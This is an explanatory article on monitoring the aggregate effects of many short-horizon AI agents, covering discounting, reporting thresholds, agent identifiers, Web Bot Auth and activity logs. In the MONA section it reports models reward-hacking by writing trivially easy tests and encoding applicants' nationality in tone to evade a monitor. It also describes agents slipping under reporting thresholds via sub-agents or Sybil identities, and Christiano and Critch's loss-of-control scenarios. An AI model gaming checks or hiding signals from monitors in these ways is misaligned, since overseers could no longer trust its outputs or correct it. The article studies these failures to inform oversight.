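# Monitoring the cumulative effects of many short-horizon AI agents

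## What can many short-horizon agents do together that none of them weighs?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts in the world through tools, such as a web browser, a payment account or a programming environment, with limited human direction. Monitoring the cumulative effects of AI agents means measuring, from outside, what a very large number of them do together over months and years. This includes how much computing capacity or money they accumulate, how far they move prices, and how badly people would manage without them. The reason to monitor these effects is that forecasts about individual agents can all be correct and still leave out what the agents do in total.

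An instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own task, memory and permissions. A fleet is all the instances being considered, whether one organisation runs them or thousands do. The deployer is the organisation that runs an agent and serves it to users, and the principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. For example, a travel company might deploy an agent whose principal is the customer booking a flight. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visibility into AI Agents* that instances of the same system can have different tools and can behave differently depending on their prompts. This is one reason why testing a system before release isn't enough to establish what its instances will do afterwards.

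An impact estimate is a forecast, made by an agent or its deployer, of the side effects of that agent's actions. It could be a document that the deployer writes once, or a number that the agent computes before each step. The aggregate effect is the combined effect of the whole fleet, including effects that arise only because instances interact.

A short-horizon (or myopic) agent chooses actions by their near-term results and gives later results little or no weight. Such an agent is easy to confuse with one that can only do short tasks, partly because the evaluation organisation METR uses "time horizon" for task length. METR's measure is how long skilled people need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts public models at up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.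 These hours measure human labour, and models usually finish much faster than people do, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains.

An agent is short-horizon in the sense that matters here if it weighs only near-term consequences. We can't infer this from how long the work would take a person or how long the agent runs. An agent could do work on a shop's pricing software that would take a skilled person 27 hours, and still be short-horizon because it judges every design by tomorrow's sales. An agent that decides in two seconds whether to sell a forest is not short-horizon if it weighs the next hundred years.

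### Why every estimate can miss the same harm

Suppose an agent discounts the future by multiplying the value of a result by a fixed factor $\gamma$ for each day of delay. A result $t$ days away then counts for $\gamma^t$ of its full value. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a harm one year away gets a weight of $0.9^{365}$, or about 2 in $10^{17}$, so a trillion dollars of damage in a year counts as much as two thousandths of a cent of damage today. The agent might predict the damage perfectly and still choose as if it were not coming. A cut-off has the same result, since an impact estimate that covers thirty days gives no weight to harm on day thirty-one.

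The factor of 0.9 is only an illustration, and a great deal hangs on it:

| Discount factor per day | Weight after a week | Weight after 30 days | Weight after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.00000000000000002 |
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

The agents in this table look much alike over a week, especially the lower two, but over a year one gives almost no weight to the harm while another still counts more than two thirds of it. It would be hard to distinguish 0.99 from 0.999 with a test that lasts only a few days.

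A harm can also go unnoticed when it isn't far in the future. Suppose deployers must report any agent that reserves more than 0.01% of a region's computing capacity. If 200,000 agents each reserve 0.0001%, each is at one hundredth of the reporting threshold, but together they hold 20% of the region's capacity. This can happen without any plan to corner capacity, if each agent reserves a little extra to finish today's job and gains nothing today by giving it back.

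Lowering the threshold is of limited help. To guarantee that 200,000 agents together stay under 5%, the alarm would have to go off at 0.000025% each, and lower still whenever the fleet grew. The right threshold for one agent therefore depends on how many others there are, which neither the agent nor its deployer usually knows. The way deployers count agents also matters. Chan and colleagues note that agents can start further agents to do parts of a task, and that there is no reliable way to tell when this has happened. An agent that holds 0.02% of the region trips the alarm, but ten sub-agents with 0.002% each do not, so a deployer who splits a job only for speed can avoid the alarm without meaning to.

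In the computing example, anyone who could collect all the estimates could add them up and find the 20%. When harm comes from interactions between agents, the sum is wrong. Suppose 100,000 households each have an agent that charges the family car at 7 kilowatts in whichever hour is cheapest. If one agent moves its charging from early evening to two in the morning, it slightly relieves the grid, and its impact estimate correctly shows a benefit. If all 100,000 choose two in the morning, they add 700 megawatts of demand at once and create a new peak. The estimates still add up to a large benefit, because each was calculated as if the other agents' behaviour were fixed.

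*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) calls this emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of a whole system that arises through interaction and can't be deduced from the components separately. It stresses that components that behave well don't always produce a good effect at the level of the system. Its cases, such as herding among trading agents in an electricity grid, are scenarios constructed from existing research, so they show how such a failure could work but not how often it happens. Chan and colleagues cite a real instance, the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading algorithms formed a destabilising feedback loop. A deployer would probably struggle to include interactions in its estimate, because a fleet of 200,000 instances contains about 20 billion pairs, and most interactions involve somebody else's agent.

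A case between simple addition and interaction arises when agents make the same mistake because they run on the same model. Suppose each of 200,000 agents has a 1% chance of making a certain mistake on a given day. If the mistakes are independent, about 2,000 agents err each day, give or take a hundred. If all the agents run on the same underlying model and share the flaw, then on most days none err, and on one day in a hundred all 200,000 do. The average is the same in both cases, and each agent still estimates its own risk at 1%. This can happen without the agents exchanging any messages. The difference comes from shared-model exposure, the degree to which many agents run on the same model and so tend to err together. It is a property of the fleet, and no single agent's estimate includes it.

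Making agents more far-sighted would therefore solve only part of the problem. An agent with a longer horizon would take next year's damage into account. But the longer horizon would do nothing about a reporting threshold, and it would help with interactions only if the agent could also forecast what all the other agents would do.

### From small purchases to automated firms

The worry is older than AI. In "The Tyranny of Small Decisions" (1966), the economist Alfred Kahn described how Ithaca, New York, lost its passenger railway. Travellers mostly went by car, bus or plane, and took the train when the weather ruled out the alternatives. Each decision not to take the train was reasonable and had no noticeable effect on the railway's survival. Together, the decisions ended a service that the same travellers might well have paid to keep. Nobody asked them whether they would, because the market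 only offered them a choice of how to travel that day.

Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, applied a similar idea to machine learning. Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over short periods, such as persuading a voter, and badly for goals such as helping the voter work out which candidate would bring about the society they want. Machine learning makes the measurable goals much easier to pursue. The resulting gap, in Christiano's examples, can be between fewer reported crimes and less crime, or between wealth on paper and actual control over resources. As more of the economy runs on such proxies, people fix the worst failures for a while, until that work also becomes too complicated for human reasoning and starts to follow a measurable proxy. There may be no particular moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

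That last point is uncomfortable for anyone who wants to monitor the process, and there is a related one. Among the goals that Christiano expects the system to pursue is to appear prosperous. An indicator that rises because thousands of agents have learned to raise it is a poor guide to the condition it was supposed to measure. (The second half of Christiano's essay concerns systems that actively seek influence, which is a different danger, and one that doesn't depend on short horizons.)

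*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) focuses on processes rather than the individual agents that carry them out. Critch gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker is distracted, the others keep going, and the group still arrives even if the person in front changes several times. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it tends to run its course whichever agents perform which steps. The main illustration is a "production web" of companies that automate their management, then their engineering, and trade more and more with each other, because companies that automate less fall behind. In both this story and a second version where engineering is automated first, human control shrinks until resources that people need to survive run out. Shutting down or correcting one company changes little while the competitive pressure remains.

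One objection is that agents that faithfully served their firms' owners should not end up using resources against those owners' interests. Kahn's railway partly answers this, since each traveller got exactly the journey they chose and no agent betrayed anyone, yet the travellers lost the railway. Still, losing a railway is a long way from losing human control, and owners with faithful agents could use them to notice the trend and negotiate a way out, which the travellers of Ithaca could not. Christiano and Critch offer stories that illustrate a mechanism without measuring its strength, and Christiano says that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be unlikely.

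By 2024 the concern had become more modest and practical. Chan and colleagues list "delayed and diffuse impacts" among the risks of AI agents. A diffuse impact is roughly one that is hard to observe in a single case and most apparent across many. They describe an agent that continually finds, interviews and hires staff for a company, then analyses how the new staff perform. If the agent is biased, people inside the company may not notice for years, and the worst effects may become apparent only when someone compares many companies that hire this way. They attribute the delay to long-horizon goals that users give to agents. Short-horizon agents can also have delayed and diffuse impacts, because their actions can have consequences next year even if the agents give those consequences no weight.

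### Why anyone would want a short horizon

Short horizons leave a lot out, but there is a serious safety argument against the obvious remedy of building agents that look further ahead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) make it most clearly in *MONA*. They study reinforcement learning, a training method in which an agent learns to choose actions that earn reward. They worry about reward hacking, where an agent earns high reward in a way that its designers would not want if they understood it. When the hack takes several steps, an early step can spoil the evaluation of a later one, and human overseers may not recognise the strategy at all.

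An ordinary reinforcement learner picks the action that maximises its immediate reward plus the expected sum of later rewards. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, drops the later rewards. This amounts to a discount factor of zero. In their place comes an overseer's judgement, made in advance, of how useful the action will be for the future. The agent therefore maximises

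$$r^I + r^A,$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ the overseer's approval. It can still take steps that pay off later, as long as they make sense to the overseer. What it loses is any incentive from training to set up a situation that it can exploit afterwards.

The effect is clear in small experiments. In one, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on proper tests the researchers had held back. With MONA, the model got a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

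In a second experiment, more relevant to monitoring, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them from the rewritten text alone. The researchers set up the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and sceptically for an English one, and the monitor penalised almost nothing. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and its decisions stayed the same when the researchers swapped the nationalities.

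Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge three limits of MONA. It does not prevent hacks that need only one step, such as telling users what they want to hear. It only removes an incentive, so a model might still pursue a long plan that it learned elsewhere in training. It also rules out excellent strategies whose value no overseer would have recognised. The researchers do not recommend the method for today's systems and advise developers to try better monitoring and detection first, though they doubt that this will be enough for much more capable systems.

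So deliberately short-sighted agents are mostly a proposal for later. In the meantime, agents can become short-horizon for more ordinary reasons. A deployer that rewards an agent for closed support tickets or this week's sales gets a short-horizon agent, whether or not the deployer has thought about safety.

The overseer in MONA only partly makes up for the agents' lack of foresight about aggregate effects. It can withhold approval from an action if it foresees harm that will appear next year, but it judges one action by one agent at a time. A sensible overseer would approve a request to reserve 0.0001% of a region's computing capacity. It would therefore approve 200,000 such requests, which together reserve 20% of the capacity.

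### Leaving the long run to a separate monitor

This suggests a division of labour that draws on both *MONA* and *Visibility into AI Agents*, though neither proposes it in full. The agents keep choosing by near-term results, and by an overseer's approval if they have an overseer. A separate monitor, which takes no part in the agents' work, tracks long-run trends. In the computing example, the monitor would collect figures from the region's data centres every month, add up what agents hold, compare the total with earlier months and warn someone who can set a cap. This would not require information about what any particular agent was trying to do.

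Such a monitor can track effects for years without discounting any of them, and it needs no per-agent threshold. If it measures the grid's actual load instead of adding up the agents' forecasts, the figure already includes the agents' interactions. A quantity like this, which describes a whole market, sector or network rather than one agent, is an ecosystem-level indicator. Chan and colleagues write that detecting delayed and diffuse impacts may require long-term tracking of how people use agents across many fields. They examine identifiers that mark an agent's involvement, real-time monitoring, and activity logs as a possible foundation for governance, but do not call for immediate adoption because these tools threaten privacy and can concentrate power.

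Monitoring involves difficulties that the agents don't face. A monitor observes only a share of what agents do, called its coverage. It also needs a baseline, an estimate of what the indicator would have been without the agents, because computing demand and electricity peaks have many other causes. And a trend can be detected only after it has started, so there is always some detection delay before the first warning.

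*MONA* gives another reason to keep the monitor separate. It reports an experiment that based the overseer's approval on outcomes, by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task and using the result as the approval score. The model again learned to hack the task, this time by encoding nationality in the tone of its summary so that the frozen copy would pick it up. Approval has to rest on whether an action looks good in advance, whereas a monitor of long-run trends records what actually happened. Feeding the monitor's readings back to the agents as reward would restore the incentive that the short horizon was there to remove. The readings should go to people, who can then change a rule, a price or a permission. Even that would not fully prevent the problem, because a deployer that keeps whichever versions of its agents set off no alarms will select for the same behavior, only more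 slowly.

Critch's stories offer reasons to prevent some harms in advance. In one variant, governments require regular and detailed reports from the automated companies and their banks. Countries with looser rules then attract the business, and stricter countries either relax their rules or decline. By the time people want to shut the companies down, too many of them depend on the companies to survive. Monitoring works in a sense, but it leads to no action. In the original version, monitoring fails earlier because the companies stop using human-run banks, which are too slow. The paper trail ends, and auditors can no longer work out who is doing what.

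## How can outsiders tell which agent acted, and for whom?

A monitor can measure how much of a region's data centre capacity is in use without information about AI agents. To work out how much of that use comes from agents, and whether they belong to thousands of owners or only a few, it needs the agents' activity to carry identifiers. An agent identifier is a mark or credential showing that an agent took part in an interaction, and sometimes which agent it was and for whom it acted.

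In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues describe three choices in designing an identifier, including which of the agent's outputs carry it. A picture can hold a watermark, though a determined user may be able to remove it. A request to another computer service can carry a header, a short labelled line sent with the request. Designers could also limit identifiers to important outputs, such as purchases or requests for computing capacity above a certain amount. That would save effort, but it has the same weakness as per-agent reporting thresholds, since any number of smaller requests would go unmarked.

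Designers also choose who can see the identifier. When an agent pays for something, the bank, the seller and the company behind the payment software could each receive it. Other agents may need it too if anyone is to notice risks that arise between agents. Finally, designers choose whether the identifier points to one particular agent or only shows that some agent was involved. The EU's AI Act already requires companies in some cases to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, but Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *IDs for AI Systems* that those people may still not know which system it is.

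### What an identifier could carry

An identifier is more useful when it links to further information about the agent, which Chan and colleagues call an agent card. The card would describe the underlying system, including the model it runs on, its test results and earlier incidents. It would also describe the instance: whether a person or another agent started it, which tools and permissions it has, whether it has a fixed lifetime, and both the goal the user gave it and the one it appears to follow. The card could also name the user, the developers and the company that supplies the computing power.

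Of these entries, the underlying model and who started each instance would help most in monitoring cumulative effects. A monitor could measure shared-model exposure by counting how many agents in a market run on the same model, and could trace sub-agents back to the agent that created them. But a full card would reveal a lot about the user, so Chan and colleagues want cards to include more detail for riskier activities.

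*IDs for AI Systems* gets closer to a working format, in which an ID consists of an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier joins a code for the system to a code for the instance, so "travelbot:88213" might be one customer's session with a travel agent. It is hard to decide when a new instance has begun. Chan and colleagues suggest that a session keeps its ID when the user closes and reopens it. If the user asks for a second version of an answer and then continues from both, each branch gets its own ID with a link to their common ancestor. A system assembled from several existing instances gets a new ID that links to its parts.

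Records linking each sub-agent to the agent that started it can help investigators trace a scam. For example, a user's agent might start several sub-agents, perhaps with different deployers, that each make fraudulent phone calls. If the telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of the call, investigators can follow the links back to the original agent and its user. But users can easily avoid these links. A user who copies an old conversation into a fresh session gets an agent that continues the old one's work without any recorded connection to it.

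A false ID could be worse than none, because it could lead investigators to an innocent person. Chan and colleagues describe three attacks. Someone could alter an ID on its way to the recipient, forge one in another issuer's name, or attach a genuine ID to the wrong agent. Ordinary web encryption protects against alteration, and digital signatures protect against forgery. To prevent the third attack, the issuer has to tie the ID to particular outputs of the agent. Even a perfectly secure ID can give inaccurate information about the agent. For example, OpenAI released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the system, and a secure ID would still have linked to that document.

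*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes identity binding, which means authenticating the legal identity of a person or company and then linking it to an agent or the agent's actions. The identity need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and disclose it when the law requires, much as internet providers hand over customer details in a criminal investigation. Chan and colleagues propose binding mainly for accountability and trust, and they explicitly leave aside more diffuse impacts such as widespread unemployment. Using it to count the actions of a fleet of agents would therefore extend their proposal.

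They also discuss certificates, with which a third party vouches for some property of an agent, and give a discouraging precedent. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did no checking, and one researcher found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it.

### What exists in late 2026

The most developed instrument is Web Bot Auth, a protocol for signing web requests. Websites used to recognise automated visitors by network address or by a line of text naming the visitor's software. Anyone can copy the text, and cloud companies share and reassign the addresses. With Web Bot Auth, as Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, an operator instead creates a pair of matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a fixed location on its own website. Its software uses the secret key to compute a signature for each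 request, covering at least the domain name of the site visited, and adds a pointer to the published key. The site fetches that key and checks that the signature fits. Only someone with the secret key could have produced the signature, so the check identifies whose software sent the request.

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, proposed the protocol in May 2025 and was using it by July. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted the draft on 1 September 2026, according to the history of the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026).

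Agents have adopted request signing unevenly. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, and was the only one of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) to do so. Google has since begun to sign some of its agent's requests, but calls this experimental and advises websites to keep checking network addresses by default. Amazon signs browser traffic from its agent platform with one key for the whole service, and plans to introduce keys for individual customers. *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era* (Le Hegaret, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's agent produced 7% of the agent traffic that the security company HUMAN observed in June 2026. The share from all signing agents could be higher, but most of the traffic came from other companies' products.

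A signature proves little to a website that doesn't recognise the signer, so websites need registries of known signers. Cloudflare keeps a list of verified bots and signed agents, and in October 2025 it published a format that others can use for such lists. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* criticises Cloudflare's list as a form of gatekeeping. Operators must apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and generate enough traffic, and they are removed if they become inactive. This is the wrong filter for monitoring cumulative effects because it excludes small operators, however many there are, though it may be sensible quality control for websites.

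Visa and Mastercard were early adopters of Web Bot Auth. In October 2025, they used it as the basis for their schemes for purchases by agents, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay. Rabobank and Mastercard later completed the first card payment by an agent in the Netherlands. Purchases are still a small part of what agents do online. According to HUMAN, 2.3% of agent visits in June 2026 were to checkout and payment pages.

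Internally, organisations usually treat an agent as running software rather than as a kind of user. According to *AI Identity* (2026), such software receives a short digital document stating what it is and which organisation vouches for it. The survey also covers credentials that bind an agent to its human or organisational owner, so that an auditor can trace the agent back to a person. These credentials are close to what *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposed. *Binding Agent ID* (2025), a prototype, goes further by using biometric checks to tie the operator to a cryptographic proof of exactly which program ran.

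Identifiers for the people behind agents are even newer. In August, Fortune (2026) reported on a Cloudflare service that gives a user a permanent web address as an identity. The user can assign it to several agents and keep it pseudonymous. In November, Cloudflare introduced a "Hashed User ID", which a website can use to act against one abusive account without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent (Rijo, 2026). Cloudflare also announced a coalition to take this work to standards bodies, but did not name its members.

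Governments are further behind. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government's industry department, lists agent identity standards among the missing pieces that other controls depend on. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) names six organisations working on AI standards of some kind, besides the IETF and the web standards body W3C. But basic questions remain open. According to *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026), engineers at an IETF meeting in November 2026 were still discussing whether an identifier should refer to a piece of software or to one running instance of it.

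### One purchase, from user to bank

Suppose Maria asks a shopping agent to buy running shoes by Friday for at most €120. The deployer knows Maria's account and can record her instruction and everything the agent does. The shop can't know about the €120 limit unless the agent carries a permission that the shop can check. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, who heads an industry alliance for log-in standards, calls for common standards for this kind of proof.

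The agent visits the shop's website and signs its requests. The shop can verify that the requests come from the deployer and record this with the pages visited and the order. If the deployer uses one key for all its customers, the signature doesn't show that the agent is acting for Maria, or whether the same instance visited yesterday.

Web Bot Auth does not require a signature to cover the body of a request, which usually carries the contents of an order form. To cover the body, the agent must also compute a digest, a short code derived from the content, and sign it. Rijo explains that the designers left this optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages. Without a signed digest, the shop can use the signature to prove that the deployer's software contacted it, but not that the agent ordered this pair of shoes at this price.

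If the agent needs Maria's customer account, it has to log in as her. PPC Land notes that from the server's side this looks much like an attempt to steal the account, because the difference is whether Maria agreed, which ordinary server logs don't show.

Card schemes can add information at checkout. According to Cloudflare (2025), the Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants determine an agent's identity and intent. A careful shop could then run the checks that Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, recommends for any consequential request. It would verify who sent the request, whether Maria's permission is still valid and covers this exact action, and whether the purchase fits the shop's own limits. Those limits might include asking Maria to confirm anything unusual. If these checks pass, the shop completes the sale and sends Maria a receipt so that she can challenge the purchase.

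Maria's bank has already verified her legal identity, as banking rules require. It can record the card, the amount and the shop, but it can record that an agent made the purchase only if the payment message carries an identifier for the agent. If the agent typed Maria's card number into an ordinary browser, the bank's record looks the same as for any other purchase by Maria.

The deployer knows the agent and the account, the shop knows the deployer and the order, and the bank knows the person and the amount. Measuring how much agents spend on each person's behalf would require joining the three sets of records, which is hard to do reliably unless they all use the same identifier.

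### Why counting requires an owner

A monitor can calculate some totals without knowing who the agents are or whom they act for. For example, it can add up the computing capacity that agents hold as long as each reservation is marked as an agent's. It needs more identifying information to find out how many people or companies are behind that total, or whether one of them holds most of it.

| What the identifier shows | Example | What a monitor can count |
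|---|---|---|
| Some agent took part | A notice that the caller is an AI system | Agents' share of all activity |
| Which service sent the request | A Web Bot Auth signature | Activity per deployer |
| Which account at that service | A Hashed User ID | Accounts per deployer |
| Which instance | A system code plus an instance code | Instances, and their successors if linked |
| Which legal person or company | Identity binding | Owners, and what each one's agents hold together |

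On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, registered agents far outnumbered their human owners. The site soon advertised more than 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at the security company Wiz found its database open to outsiders and reported in February 2026 that it listed only about 17,000 human owners, or roughly one for every 88 agents. According to Wiz, anyone could register agents in bulk with a simple program, and the site did not check whether an "agent" was an AI system or a person running a script.

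Treating the 1.5 million agents as the number of people using agents on the site would overstate that number by a factor of 88. Little can be inferred from this ratio about who controlled what, because it would be the same if every owner had 88 agents or if one owner had a million and the others had about 29 each. To tell these cases apart, a monitor worried about concentration would have to link each agent to its owner. The 17,000 identified owners also may not all be different people.

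In a Sybil attack, someone creates many identities to gain influence that one identity would not have. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of a man who generated music synthetically, set up many fake accounts to stream it, and defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars. Agents make such attacks easier because each false identity can behave plausibly without a person operating it. False identities can also keep an owner under a reporting threshold, as can splitting a job among sub-agents.

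Miscounting can happen without deceit when one agent continues another's work. Suppose a company starts a fresh instance every morning, gives it the previous day's notes, and shuts it down at night. Each instance reserves an extra 0.0001% of a region's computing capacity for the day's work, has no reason to look back further than the previous day, and never releases what its predecessors reserved. A monitor that counts by instance finds 365 small agents in a year, each at one hundredth of a 0.01% reporting threshold, while one that counts by principal finds a single company that crosses the threshold after 101 days and ends the year with 0.0365%. Linking each instance to its owner would be enough to catch this, even if the company kept no record of which instance succeeded which. Links between successive instances would also help, but only if the company created them.

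The privacy problem is also worst here. Flanagan compares knowing that someone looked at several airlines' websites with knowing that they asked an agent for a cheap flight that suits a particular medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An identifier that follows a person's agents from site to site would let someone piece together such details. Some engineers are therefore trying to reduce identification. In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose a way for websites to sort wanted from unwanted traffic and limit its rate without tying any request to a specific sender. Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google and Microsoft are developing a protocol with a similar aim (Constantin, 2026, *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*).

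These systems could protect a website from abuse while leaving a monitor unable to add up what one principal's agents do across many sites. Under one conceivable compromise, each shop would receive a different pseudonym for Maria, and an intermediary able to match the pseudonyms would publish only totals. Shops could not combine their records about her, and the monitor would still count her once. But the intermediary would hold a very sensitive file, and her privacy would depend on how well it was guarded and who could demand access.

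### Agents that stay unmarked, and keys that are hard to withdraw

A fair objection is that only honest deployers will have their agents identify themselves. Loosemore warns that some agents work inside the customer's browser or app and may be indistinguishable from the customer. Six of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index presented themselves to websites in ways that mimic human visitors. A deployer may do this without bad intentions, because an agent that identifies itself is easier to block. Cloudflare's customers, for example, can already block particular agents on just the pages that carry advertising.

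One reply is that services can offer something in return for identification. Chan and colleagues suggest that providers require an identifier for access to important tools, such as payments. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues also suggest separate channels for agents, with higher request limits, which would attract agents that work better there than on pages designed for people. They note that this incentive may be temporary, because it weakens as agents get better at using ordinary websites. *IDs for AI Systems* is more cautious and recommends that services continue to admit agents without IDs, so its proposal would still leave gaps in identification.

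The objection is also weaker for cumulative effects than for crime. An investigator looking for one fraudster gains nothing when a million honest agents identify themselves. But if the worry is that ordinary agents together use up a resource or make people depend on them, most of those agents have nothing to hide, and marking them would show much of the trend. It might not show all of it, because unmarked agents could behave differently, and their number would have to be estimated separately.

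Researchers are also trying to recognise agents that do not identify themselves. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) describes sending AI tools to specially built test sites and collecting their fingerprints, the technical traits that a visitor's software gives away. These traits might show which product someone is using, but it is hard to see how they could show whom the agent is acting for.

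Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that a website's operator can know who is visiting without knowing whether to let them in. That matters a great deal to a shop deciding whether to accept an order, but less to a monitor, which can add up what agents hold regardless of what any of them intended.

Self-hosted agents are harder to identify because someone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer has no deployer to issue an identifier. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation that automatically gives websites free security certificates and helped make encrypted connections common. A similar service could issue identifiers to self-hosted agents, and Web Bot Auth already allows anyone with a domain name to publish a key. But free, automatic identities give no protection against Sybil attacks, because a person with a hundred domain names can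 have a hundred identities. An issuer can prevent this by verifying who each applicant is, but this makes the service less easy to use and less private.

Cloud companies could also ask customers who run very large self-hosted fleets to show that their agents carry identifiers, since these fleets need a lot of hardware and usually rent it. Chan and colleagues worry that, because a handful of companies dominate the cloud market, watching all their customers would come close to watching much of society. They also suggest a milder option: courts and regulators could treat users who adopt identifiers more leniently if their agents cause harm.

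Web Bot Auth has no mechanism for revocation, the withdrawal of an identifier that someone has stolen or misused. An operator that loses control of its secret key can remove the matching public key from its website, but other sites continue to accept the old key until they refresh their stored copies. If a site refreshes once a day, a thief can keep using the key there for up to a day. Signatures expire after at most 24 hours under the draft's recommendation and after about a minute under Cloudflare's, but this only prevents someone from reusing an intercepted signature, since a thief with the key can make new ones.

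Withdrawing a deployer's key is also crude, because it shuts out all of that deployer's customers. The Hashed User ID addresses this problem. A presentation to the IETF on the anti-abuse service reCAPTCHA proposed a similar scheme, in which each entity behind an operator would have its own reputation but there would be no authoritative record of who the users are. Bad users would lower the operator's reputation, which would give the operator a reason to remove them.

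A removed user can still come back with a new account and the same instructions, unless the issuer checks new applicants against old ones. For slow, cumulative effects, this matters more than a day's delay in withdrawing a key. One more day adds little to a trend that took a year to build up, but if nobody connects the owner's new identity to the old one, the monitor's count for that owner starts again from zero.

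## What should activity logs record, and who can combine them?

Linking an owner's new identity to the old one helps only if someone still has a record of activity under the old one. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues distinguish real-time monitoring from activity logs. Real-time monitoring software checks each action as it happens and can flag, pause or block it, but it need not store anything. An activity log stores selected inputs, outputs and tool calls for later analysis. For example, a filter in a messaging app can delete a harmful message at once, whether or not the company keeps a copy of the chat.

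Chan and colleagues reported in 2024 that some cloud providers offered business customers language models without logging, as long as the provider could check for abuse in real time. Google's version still kept records for 72 hours.

Real-time monitoring works well for clear rules, such as a spending cap or a ban on certain tools. It can also cover many agents at once, for example by flagging when sellers' prices start to move together. But it catches only problems that someone can recognise as they happen. A request to reserve another 0.0001% of a region's computing capacity looks the same on day 300 as on day 1, and is worth noticing only because of the 299 requests before it.

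A real-time monitor could keep a running total for each customer, as a spending cap already does, but its designer has to decide in advance what to add up. If someone asks in 2029 whether agents running on one model have been accumulating capacity since 2027, they won't be able to tell from per-customer totals, but they might from a log.

Logs also have to be kept after an agent stops running. Chan and colleagues point out that its effects may appear later, and that investigators may need to join its log to the log of an agent that continues its work. They also suggest recording how long an agent has run, how much computing it has used and whether it reads and writes external memory. The record of memory use could be particularly useful. If Tuesday's instance opens the notes that Monday's instance wrote, that is good evidence that it is continuing Monday's work, even if nobody linked their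 identifiers.

### What each company can see

As in Maria's purchase, the deployer sees the most, but only for its own agents. A tool provider, such as a booking site or a payment service, sees only the requests that reach its tool, but it sees them from every deployer's agents, so it is better placed to notice how agents affect its part of the market. A computing provider sees how much hardware each customer uses and for how long. It may not be able to tell whether a customer is running agents or a weather simulation, but it has some view of agents that companies run on rented machines without any deployer.

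Suppose a logistics company uses agents from three deployers, and each deployer's agents reserve 0.004% of a region's computing capacity for it. Each deployer sees an amount below a 0.01% reporting threshold, although together the agents hold 0.012%. The data centre's operator would notice the total if the reservations were in the logistics company's name, but not if they were made through the deployers' own accounts, because it couldn't tell that they were all for the same company.

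RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* lists more than a dozen commercial products for logging agents. The uses it describes, such as detecting misuse, noticing when a model's performance drifts and measuring cost savings, mostly concern one organisation's own agents. Adding up what agents hold across many organisations requires those organisations to record the same things in the same way.

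### A minimal record

The following record would be enough to add up resources by principal, underlying model and sector. It is for day 101 at the company from the previous section that starts a fresh instance every morning. In this example, five processors make up 0.0001% of the region's capacity.

| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 April 2027, 09:20 | Ordering events and measuring growth |
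| Instance | planner:5521 | Telling one running copy from another |
| Predecessor or parent | planner:5498 | Joining successors and sub-agents |
| Principal | Pseudonym P-7K3 | Totals by owner |
| Underlying model | Model M, version 4.1 | Totals by model, and so shared-model exposure |
| Sector | Freight transport | Totals by sector |
| Resource and unit | Reserved processors | Adding like to like |
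| Change | +5 | Growth, including releases as negative numbers |
| Amount principal now holds | 505 | A total that survives the deletion of older records |
| Transaction number | Issued by the data centre | Avoiding double counting |

Some of these fields prevent large errors, even though they look redundant. If an agent reserves 100 processors every morning and returns them every evening, adding up only its reservations would give 36,500 processors after a year, although it never held more than 100 at once. A shared transaction number helps a monitor avoid counting a reservation twice if the deployer and the data centre both report it.

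It can be unclear which sector to record. If a hospital's agent buys electricity, the purchase could belong to health care or to energy. Either choice would work if every deployer made the same one, and deployers could use the industry codes that statistical offices already use. The amount held is also difficult to record, because each deployer can report it only for its own agents. In the logistics example, each deployer would enter a third of the true figure.

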